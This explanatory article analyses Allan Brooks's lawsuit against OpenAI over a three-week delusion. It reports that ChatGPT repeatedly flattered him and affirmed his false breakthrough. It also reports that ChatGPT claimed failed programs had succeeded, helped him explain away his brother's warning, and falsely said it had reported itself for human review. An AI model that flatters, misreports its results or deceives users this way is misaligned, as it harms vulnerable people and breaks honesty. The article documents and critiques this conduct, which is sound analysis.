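# Allan Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI over delusions he says ChatGPT induced

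## What happened to Allan Brooks, and the seven lawsuits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Ontario, Canada, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Superior Court of California in Los Angeles County. Brooks alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a delusion, lasting about three weeks in May 2025, that he had invented a form of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He was 47 and had no history of mental illness. He alleges that the episode damaged his career, finances, reputation and relationships. He seeks compensation under product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and wants the court to order changes to ChatGPT.

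Brooks's lawyers set out his side in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*. A complaint opens a civil suit and states allegations that the plaintiff must later prove. No trial has yet tested the allegations in this one. But there is a good deal of evidence about the episode outside the court papers, because Brooks kept the whole conversation and gave it to other people to read.

During those weeks, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI launched in May 2024. Much of the dispute concerns the model's sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It also concerns memory, the ChatGPT feature that carries details from past conversations into new ones. What happened to Brooks is popularly called "AI psychosis", meaning delusions that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. News outlets have reported dozens of such cases, according to Columbia Magazine.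 *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the term is not a formal psychiatric diagnosis. Brooks's lawyers prefer "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not an established diagnosis either.

### Three weeks in May

The best independent account comes from Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times*, whose August 2025 investigation also ran in syndication as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks gave them a full export of his chats, which ran to more than 3,000 pages, with about 90,000 words from Brooks and over a million from ChatGPT. They read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to search and summarise the rest, and wrote code to check their statistics. The article discloses that the *Times* was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time. The main source for the day-by-day chronology is *Man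 vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a *Toronto Life* profile that mixes quoted messages with Brooks's recollections.

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and later asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. It first gave an ordinary textbook definition. The conversation moved on to whether mathematics really describes nature, and Brooks remarked that it seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "an incredibly insightful way to put it". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the *Times*, identified this exchange as the point where ChatGPT's tone changed from fairly straightforward to flattering. By Milton's count, only 36 messages separated the question about pi from a reply crediting Brooks with having "pierced the veil".

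This led to a vague theory that numbers are not fixed but "emerge" over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and called it revolutionary. Brooks objected that he had never finished high school. He recalled to Michigan Public (2026) that the chatbot said this gave him "a unique perspective"; in the logs, it lists people without formal degrees, including Leonardo da Vinci. Around midnight on the first day, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy."

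Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT offered to test the theory on practical problems and then on cryptography. Hill and Freedman found that it wrote real computer programs at first, but when these made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had no training in computer science and could not tell real results from false ones. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, looked at the formulas and programs for the *Times* and was unpersuaded. He said the material blurred technical terms with looser, everyday senses of the same words, which "raises red flags for a mathematician".

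Toner says the conversation kept escalating because chatbots work like "improv machines". A language model predicts what text should come next, partly from the conversation so far. Once the transcript reads like the story of a great discovery, the most likely continuation is more discovery, and advice to get some sleep becomes less likely.

On 13 May, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. In a reply that his lawyers reproduce with its timestamp, ChatGPT denied it and added that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys". Hill and Freedman report that Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and that ChatGPT reassured him every time.

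Brooks believed he had to warn someone that the encryption was broken. From 15 May he sent messages drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and several security experts. He also presented himself on LinkedIn as an independent researcher, as ChatGPT had suggested. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others hadn't answered because his findings were so serious, and on 17 May it described surveillance by a national security agency as "now probable". Milton reports that Brooks started looking through his curtains before going out, expecting to see a black van.

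Two days later Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic. The long reply, also reproduced in Tech Justice Law Project's complaint, gave reasons why he was not delusional and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. It is probably the most damaging message in the file, because someone who knew Brooks had noticed the problem and ChatGPT gave him arguments for ignoring it. By then he was skipping meals and sleeping badly. The supposed applications had spread to levitation and talking to animals, and they later included a decoded message from aliens.

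Both the complaint and the *Times* put the total at 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. Elsewhere the complaint gives "over ten hours per day", and Milton's dates, 6 to 24 May, cover only 19 days. Brooks was working remotely and looking after his children for part of this time, so 14 hours a day of continuous typing is hard to believe. The *Times* counted more than 5,000 exchanges, or roughly one every three and a half minutes across 300 hours. The total may well include time when the chat was open while Brooks did something else or his old laptop ran code.

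The complaint is the only source for some details, including a message in which ChatGPT told Brooks, who had described himself as obsessed from waking to sleeping, that this was obsession in its "most sacred form". Another is a sales pitch for a paid subscription that would let Brooks and ChatGPT collaborate "almost like lab partners". Anyone with the logs could check these details, but the broader allegation that OpenAI designed the product to manipulate people like Brooks depends on what the company knew and intended, which the logs cannot establish.

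### How the belief collapsed

Brooks stopped believing in his discovery with the help of a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, though it took two attempts. In the first, which Milton describes but the complaint omits, Gemini answered that, if chronoarithmics were viable, it would be the work of a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May Brooks tried again with a more neutral, hypothetical question, and Gemini put the odds that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

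That omission matters a little, because a test by Hill and Freedman supports the same conclusion. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the conversation, fewer than 20 messages at a time, and asked each for the next reply. Both models confirmed the supposed breakthroughs, much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that Gemini got the answer right on 24 May because it received the whole story at once in a fresh chat, rather than because Google had solved a problem that OpenAI had missed.

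Brooks spent half an hour passing each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT reversed its position and apologized at length for having "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". His lawyers present this as an acknowledgement of manipulation by ChatGPT and OpenAI. The apology is weak evidence of that, or of how the earlier replies came about, because a model that tends to agree with its user will also agree with an accusation.

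Brooks later demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It repeatedly and falsely assured him that it had, at one point describing the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reported on a study of the full chats by Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years. Adler knew that ChatGPT had no self-reporting function when he worked there, but its messages were so insistent that he asked the company whether it had since added one. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

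Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. Adler judged the responses mostly generic or irrelevant; some gave advice about personalisation settings. Eventually an agent wrote that the case went beyond typical errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Brooks's lawyers quote this line, but it comes from a support agent's email, not from any investigation that OpenAI has made public.

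It is unclear whether Brooks was clinically ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the *Times*, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She also considered his cannabis use significant, because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, but he accepts that he smoked more as the stress grew. A therapist he began seeing in July told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither opinion is a diagnosis made at the time, because Vasan worked from a transcript and the therapist met Brooks weeks after he had stopped believing.

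### What OpenAI had changed in April 2025

Brooks had used ChatGPT for about two years, for recipes, emails and advice during his divorce, without anything like this happening. His lawyers say it happened this time because the product had changed, and they point to two events in the month before the conversation about pi.

One was an expansion of memory. ChatGPT could already store particular facts about a user. From 10 April 2025, it could also draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated). (The *Times* dates the feature to February.) Toner thought this might make the problem worse, since a new chat no longer starts from nothing. But OpenAI first released the expanded version only to paying customers, and free users got a lighter one on 3 June. Brooks was on the free version when he asked about pi, and Milton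 dates his upgrade to 8 May. If those dates are right, the early flattery, including the "not even remotely crazy" reply, came before he had the new feature, which could have mattered only later, when he was already absorbed.

The other event was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, so the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been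 limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

According to the same post, the standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It now calls that decision "the wrong call".

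OpenAI says the withdrawal took about a day, so Brooks, who started on 6 May, would have been talking to the restored version. His lawyers call it a "purported rollback" and say it did not protect him. The April update is less useful to his case than it first appears, because during those three weeks in May he probably never used the model that OpenAI withdrew. It does help him show what the company knew, because four days before he asked about pi, OpenAI said publicly that sycophantic behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

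### The seven suits

Brooks posted about his experience on Reddit, where the *Times* found him. In June 2025 he contacted Meetali Jain, a lawyer who runs the Tech Justice Law Project. The group brings strategic lawsuits against technology companies and had already helped sue Character.AI, another chatbot company, over the death of a teenager. Its partner in the OpenAI cases is the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to bring product liability claims against social media companies. The lawyers took Brooks's case without a guarantee of payment, and he pays nothing up front. He has since left recruiting for a paid job with the Human Line, a support and advocacy group for people with similar experiences, so he now has a professional as well as a personal stake in the argument.

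The two organisations filed all seven suits on the same day, and Tech Justice Law Project (2025) listed them in a press release. Each plaintiff sued in a California state court, though none of the seven users lived there.

| Plaintiff | User concerned | Outcome | Court (county) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher and Alicia Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23, Texas | Died by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Cedric Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17, Georgia | Died by suicide | San Francisco |
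| Karen Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26, Florida | Died by suicide | San Francisco |
| Jennifer Fox | Joe Ceccanti, 48, Oregon | Died by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | Himself, 30, Wisconsin | Survived | San Francisco |
| Hannah Madden | Herself, 32, North Carolina | Survived | Los Angeles |
| Allan Brooks | Himself, 48, Ontario | Survived | Los Angeles |

In the four cases that concern deaths, the families allege that ChatGPT became a confidant to someone in distress and failed to direct that person to help. *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits, 4 involving suicides* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) noted that these cases followed an earlier suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the suicide of another teenager.

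Irwin's allegations are the closest to Brooks's. According to Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), ChatGPT praised Irwin's speculative theory of faster-than-light travel as groundbreaking, and by May 2025, the month of Brooks's episode, Irwin needed inpatient psychiatric care for mania and psychosis. Madden alleges that ChatGPT addressed her in the voice of divine beings, encouraged her to quit her job and dismissed her worries about debt, leaving her close to bankruptcy. Brooks did not go to hospital and kept his job through the episode, so his claim depends more than theirs on harm to his reputation and state of mind.

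Brooks's suit has since become part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. In October 2026 Jain's organisation, now called Tech Justice Law, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

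## The case that Brooks makes against OpenAI

Brooks brings five claims. Two rest on strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless. One of these alleges a design defect, meaning that ChatGPT's design made it dangerous, and the other alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users of dangers it knew or could have known about. Two more claims allege the same failings as negligence. The fifth is under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

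Bringing overlapping claims for strict liability and negligence helps Brooks. Strict liability depends on what the product was like, so he does not have to show what anyone at OpenAI was thinking, but it applies only if the law treats ChatGPT as a product. Negligence can apply even if ChatGPT is not a product, but he must show that a reasonable company would have acted differently. Under either claim, he must also prove that the failing was a substantial factor in what happened to him.

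### The design argument

The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win on either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. On this second test, *Barker* requires OpenAI to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers once Brooks shows that the design caused his injury.

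Tech Justice Law Project's complaint makes a weaker argument about consumer expectations than its facts allow. The lawyers write that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a trusted confidant and then give "detailed false instructions regarding finances", but that is not really what happened to Brooks, who had asked what pi was. Most people know that a chatbot can get a fact wrong, but few would expect one to insist for weeks that it had helped a user break encryption, however often the user asked whether any of it was real. OpenAI will probably cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which limits the consumer expectations test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Chatbots are new, but hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so this defense is weaker than it would have been a few years ago.

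The risk-benefit argument starts with ChatGPT's features. Memory, which OpenAI turned on by default, stored Brooks's interests and beliefs, and ChatGPT drew on them in its replies. ChatGPT also wrote in the first person, expressed sympathy, agreed with him and praised him. It kept offering to do more, beginning with its first answer about pi, which ended by asking whether he wanted a diagram. These features would matter little in a request for a recipe, but Brooks's lawyers argue that they produce an "echo chamber of one" over a long conversation with someone who has started to believe something false.

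The same list of features appears in the lawyers' petition to coordinate the ChatGPT suits, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). A common theory makes it easier to handle many cases together, but Brooks still has to show which features mattered in his case. Flattery is the strongest candidate. Memory is a weaker one, because he apparently did not have the expanded version when the praise began. ChatGPT's human-like manner probably mattered more in the suits where users treated it as a friend.

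His lawyers go further and allege that OpenAI chose these features to keep people talking. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who studies delusional conversations, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the problem is more a badly calibrated set of social habits than "the evil AI". He said models extend conversations and defer to users because that makes them better assistants, but they have no way to slow a conversation that is going wrong. Brooks doesn't need to refute this to win on strict liability or negligence, since neither requires intent and, on Moore's account, that inability would still be a design problem.

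Brooks's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT to stop conversations that reinforce delusions, since it already built it to refuse some requests. For example, ChatGPT declines to provide the full text of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, because the book is under copyright. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a request for a named book is easy to recognise, whereas a conversation about an unusual theory of numbers might involve a delusion, a novel or a hobby. Ending a conversation is also a much bigger step than refusing one request.

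A gentler alternative would serve Brooks better. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler suggested to Nolan that chatbots nudge people to end long sessions and start new ones. That would have taken little effort, and it is consistent with Gemini's correct answer in a new chat on 24 May.

Later models also suggest that the problem is at least partly fixable. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) reports a test of five models on the same escalating delusional conversation, using three different amounts of it as context. Human raters put GPT-4o in a high-risk group whose replies tended to get worse as the context grew. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 Instant was in the safer group, which responded to the same material with stronger safety interventions. This is good evidence that a safer chatbot is possible, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could have built one by May 2025, the relevant date here.

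### What Adler measured

Adler published his analysis in October 2025 in a Substack post, "Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis". To measure how ChatGPT had treated Brooks, he used classifiers that OpenAI had developed and made public as part of research with MIT, as Landymore reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

A classifier of this kind is essentially a question put to another language model. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a first set of classifiers in which the model receives a snippet of conversation with one message marked, and a question about that message, such as whether the assistant used a pet name. The model answers yes, no or unsure. Adler ran classifiers on one conversation, "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", to detect behaviour that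 can feed delusions. The conversation contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT.

| Behaviour | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

These numbers cover only about 4% of ChatGPT's replies to Brooks, if the *Times* count of more than 5,000 exchanges is right. Adler noted on his chart that the rate varied between conversations. Landymore left that out and presented the figures as if they described ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in general.

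The chart also has no baseline showing how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations, and an encouraging reply to a nervous student might trigger some of them. Phang and colleagues caution that their classifiers give descriptive statistics about patterns of use, "rather than a high-precision description of individual interactions". Researchers at Stanford similarly call automated tools for analysing chat logs imperfect and recommend caution about the proportions they produce. A flag for over-validation shows that ChatGPT was effusive, but it does not show that Brooks was deluded.

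For the lawsuit, the existence of the tools matters more than the exact percentages. OpenAI and MIT published their paper in April 2025, the month before Brooks asked about pi. They had already run about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, without people reading the conversations. So OpenAI could look for troubling patterns across large numbers of conversations, even if it had not built these tools to interrupt individual users.

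Brooks's lawyers do not know whether OpenAI ran any such tool on his chats. They allege that either its safeguards failed or it chose not to use them. Reporting by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of *The New York Times*, excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), suggests the second. They found that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. OpenAI's internal records should settle the question if the case reaches discovery.

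### The rushed launch of GPT-4o

To support the negligence claims, the lawyers point to OpenAI's conduct in the spring of 2024. According to Tech Justice Law Project's complaint, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. Citing unnamed reports, the lawyers say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm.

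The lawyers quote an OpenAI employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on catastrophic risks from AI, left a few days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Brooks's lawyers make a more useful criticism of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. They infer from the safety report published with GPT-5 in August 2025 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, where a tester asked one harmful question and recorded the answer. GPT-4o got perfect scores in several categories this way. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with conversations of several turns, and later that month it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can degrade in long conversations. A single-prompt test could not have caught what happened to Brooks, which built up over thousands of messages.

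Brooks's lawyers write in their web summary, Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, that ChatGPT's behaviour changed after OpenAI released GPT-4o. But that release came a year before Brooks's episode, and the summary doesn't address the year in between. The lawyers also say that ChatGPT had served him well for nearly two years, and GPT-4o was on the market for about half of that time. The danger may have been there from the start and appeared only once Brooks had a very long, speculative conversation, but elsewhere the lawyers blame "various model updates" for changing the product.

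The updates are the better explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in the article that *Chatbot Psychosis* excerpts, describe a series of 2025 updates that increased usage and made ChatGPT behave more like a friend and confidant. If the updates were the cause, how OpenAI tested them matters most. A few more weeks of red teaming in 2024 might have made no difference, since the team whose work was allegedly rushed evaluates catastrophic risks, and even in April 2025 OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy.

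The launch story still supports the complaint's request for punitive damages, which depends on OpenAI's attitude to risk as well as its mistakes. It is also the basis of nearly everything Brooks alleges against Altman personally, so if the launch did not cause the harm, the claims against Altman are weakened more than those against the company.

### Whether a warning would have helped

To win on strict liability, Brooks must show that OpenAI failed to warn of a danger that it knew of, or could have known of from the science of the time. Negligence requires him to show that a reasonably prudent company would have given a warning. For both claims, he has fairly good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, and some of it is stronger than the evidence in his complaint.

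Brooks's case includes OpenAI's statement of 2 May 2025 about sycophancy and mental health. Users of the withdrawn April update had reported alarming replies, including one that endorsed a decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The most telling evidence is earlier and does not appear in his complaint. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These people sound a lot like Brooks two months later. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this "got it on our radar".

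The lawyers' claim that OpenAI gave no warning at all seems too strong. When Brooks complained to OpenAI, its support staff explained in one reply "why we encourage users to approach ChatGPT critically", according to the extract from Adler's post in *Chatbot Psychosis*. The better argument is that general advice about errors does not prepare anyone for a chatbot that keeps defending the same error for three weeks. Oddly, the warnings the lawyers propose concern emotional dependency and the replacement of human relationships, but Brooks needed to know that ChatGPT might flatter him and invent test results.

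Causation is harder to prove. Brooks kept asking whether he was deluded, which suggests that he would have taken a clear warning seriously. But his brother did warn him, and ChatGPT helped him explain the warning away. A notice that he clicked through when he opened his account would probably not have worked either. A warning that interrupted the conversation in mid-May might have worked, but claiming that ChatGPT should have given one is almost the same as claiming that its design was defective.

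### Psychotherapy without a licence

The UCL prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Brooks alleges all three. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, and Brooks's lawyers cite California's ban on practising psychology without a licence. That law defines psychotherapy broadly, as using psychological methods to help someone change feelings, attitudes or behaviour that are "ineffectual or maladaptive". The lawyers say that ChatGPT did this with open-ended prompts and "clinical empathy". They also say that the practice was unfair because it undermined the policy behind licensing, and fraudulent because OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while it knew that the safety features often failed.

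The therapy theory fits Brooks's case poorly. He came to ChatGPT with a question about mathematics, nobody was trying to change maladaptive behaviour, and his complaint is that ChatGPT made his thinking worse. The theory still has some appeal, because Altman has said that many people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach", and a licensed therapist who encouraged a client's delusion could lose their licence. The lawyers write that any "therapist, teacher, and human being" would face prosecution for the same conduct. This can't be right, because telling a friend that his bad theory is brilliant is not a crime.

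The fraud argument is more promising, particularly if Brooks can identify safety claims that he saw and relied on, but the complaint does not quote any. Its most concrete UCL allegation is that he paid for a ChatGPT Plus subscription. That small expense matters because, since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the UCL only if they lost money or property.

### What Brooks wants

Brooks asks for compensation for economic losses and for pain and suffering, without naming a sum. He wants his subscription fees back, along with interest, costs and lawyers' fees. He also seeks punitive damages, for which California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. His lawyers allege that OpenAI acted with "conscious disregard" for users' safety.

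The requested court order would affect far more people. According to Tech Justice Law Project's complaint, it would require OpenAI to:

- change ChatGPT's design to reduce psychological dependency, and display prominent warnings about it;
- notify a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs;
- prohibit false and misleading advice;
- stop marketing ChatGPT as a productivity tool without safety disclosures;
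- accept quarterly audits by an independent monitor and disclose its internal safety tests every year;
- delete models and training data built from the conversations of Brooks and other consumers without appropriate safeguards, and keep auditable records of where its data comes from.

Some of these measures, such as the warnings and audits, are ordinary, but others would be hard to carry out. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never give false advice. Notifying emergency contacts might have helped Brooks, but it would require OpenAI to judge which users' beliefs are delusions and then tell their relatives. Deletion would be the most drastic, since it could extend to any model OpenAI trained on such conversations.

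### Errors in the complaint

Parts of the complaint are about someone else. Its closing request for relief names the plaintiff as "Allan Madden". Elsewhere it refers to Brooks as "her" and says that Brooks lost "her job and apartment" and followed instructions to avoid the police and take on more debt. These details resemble Hannah Madden's allegations about her job and debts, and the lawyers probably reused text from her complaint. The two suits' case numbers in the Superior Court of California are only three apart. Another passage refers to a "fatal injury", although Brooks is alive.

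The wrong facts are a careless mistake, especially in an amended complaint, and they appear in the paragraphs that are supposed to connect OpenAI's conduct to Brooks's injuries. OpenAI could use them to argue that he has not properly alleged causation. But each claim also incorporates the complaint's earlier factual account, which does describe Brooks. California courts freely allow amendments before trial, and a judge who finds a gap will usually let the plaintiff fix it. A jury would decide the case on evidence such as the chat logs, which the wrong surname in the complaint does not change.

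The lawyers also make mistakes about the evidence. They cite Adler's post under the wrong title and date it to October 2024, more than six months before the events it analyses. They define ChatGPT's memory feature as a tendency to "recall and reproduce specific training data", but that describes a different phenomenon, where a model repeats text it learned in training.

The most consequential error that Brooks's lawyers make is to credit "OpenAI's own research" with the finding that people who used sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to repair conflicts. The wording appears to come from a study that Myra Cheng and other outside academics released in October 2025, five months after the episode. That study cannot help to prove what OpenAI knew at the time, as earlier research by the company would. OpenAI did have relevant research of its own by May. Phang and colleagues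 had found that very heavy use of ChatGPT went with greater self-reported dependence. The finding is only a correlation, and they were not studying delusions, but it would have been a better source for the lawyers' point.

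## How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI has said very little about Brooks himself. When he and the other plaintiffs sued in November 2025, a spokesperson called it "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said "we're reviewing the filings to understand the details". *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) includes a longer version of the statement, in which the company added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and "guide people toward real-world support". Four months later, Milton asked about Brooks specifically and got nearly the same answer. OpenAI neither admitted nor denied anything in either statement, which is normal for a company facing a lawsuit.

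### Comments before the lawsuit

OpenAI had commented earlier, in August 2025, after the *Times* reporters sent it parts of the transcript with Brooks's permission. In the article that DT Next syndicated, a spokesperson said OpenAI was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right". Role play is an odd description of what happened, because when Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was role-playing, it said it wasn't.

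In October, after Adler published his analysis, OpenAI told Nolan that "these interactions were with an earlier version of ChatGPT" and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer a design claim, which concerns the version Brooks used. In its two published replies, OpenAI did not dispute what ChatGPT had written to him.

The company disputes the allegation that it designed ChatGPT to keep people talking. Andrea Vallone, then a safety research lead at OpenAI, told the *Times* that it optimises for retention, not engagement, meaning it wants people to come back regularly but not to chat for hours on end. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) quotes a statement by Matthew Bergman, one of Brooks's lawyers, who said OpenAI had blurred the line between tool and companion "in the name of increasing user engagement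 and market share". Vallone's distinction is reasonable, but flattery could help with retention too, since people tend to return to a product that makes them feel clever.

Asked about ChatGPT encouraging delusions, Altman said that when conversations go down "a sort of rabbit hole", the company tries to cut them off or suggest that the user think differently. That claim could cause OpenAI more trouble, because Vasan, the psychiatrist who reviewed Brooks's chats, saw no sign of this. Altman was speaking more than two months after the episode and may have meant newer safeguards, but if he meant safeguards that existed in May, they failed.

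Long before Brooks sued, OpenAI had answered the allegation that it rushed GPT-4o's launch. According to Milton, it said in the summer of 2024 that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful for our teams".

### The defence in *Raine*

OpenAI gave its fullest early statement of its legal position in another case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November and the same day published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". It wrote there that the family's complaint had quoted selectively from the chats and that OpenAI's response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". OpenAI submitted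 the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December, it said that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

In its answer, OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, it suggested that "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT might have contributed to his death. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in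 everyone else".

OpenAI could make the same causation argument against Brooks, pointing to his heavier cannabis use and perhaps to his difficult divorce, during which he lost his recruiting business. But Brooks needs to show only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, and Vasan thought it was. She said it took the delusion "from this little spark to a full-blown fire".

Earlier risk factors are a weaker argument here because Brooks reports no previous mental illness. OpenAI can ask for his medical records and might find evidence of an earlier condition. But California law makes a defendant responsible for harm to an unusually vulnerable person, including harm that a healthier person would not have suffered. An earlier condition would help OpenAI mainly if it showed that some of the harm would have happened anyway.

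OpenAI can't argue that ChatGPT directed Brooks to help during the delusion, because it recognised his distress only after the illusion had broken, when he wrote that the experience had made his mental health "2000x worse". It then suggested a mental health professional and gave him a suicide hotline. Earlier, when he mentioned that he had not eaten, it encouraged him to eat but confirmed his supposed breakthrough in the same reply. The nearest thing to a standing warning was the small print under every conversation, which read "ChatGPT can make mistakes."

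The misuse argument does not fit Brooks's case well either. Brooks was an adult asking about mathematics, and ChatGPT itself suggested many of the stranger uses. OpenAI does tell users in its terms of use not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of truth. Brooks partly followed that advice by writing to experts, but almost none of them replied.

A better defense for OpenAI is comparative fault, which reduces a plaintiff's damages by his own share of the blame. California applies this rule to strict product liability as well as negligence. A jury might, for example, hold Brooks partly responsible for dismissing his brother's warning, but it would also see the message in which ChatGPT helped him dismiss it.

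OpenAI's objection to selective quotation is unlikely to help it much. Brooks's lawyers do leave out Gemini's first reply, which was encouraging, but the *Times* reporters and Adler had the complete chats and reached similar conclusions about ChatGPT's behaviour. Brooks told Milton, "I think the whole world should read my entire chat."

### What the October 2025 figures measure

Ten days before the seven suits were filed, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress and test results for a GPT-5 update released on 3 October.

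| Area | Share of weekly users | Reduction in undesired responses from GPT-4o to updated GPT-5 | Automated test score, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of distress, had outside experts review them, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. If one person in 10,000 has a condition and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, the test will produce about ten false alarms for every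 real case.

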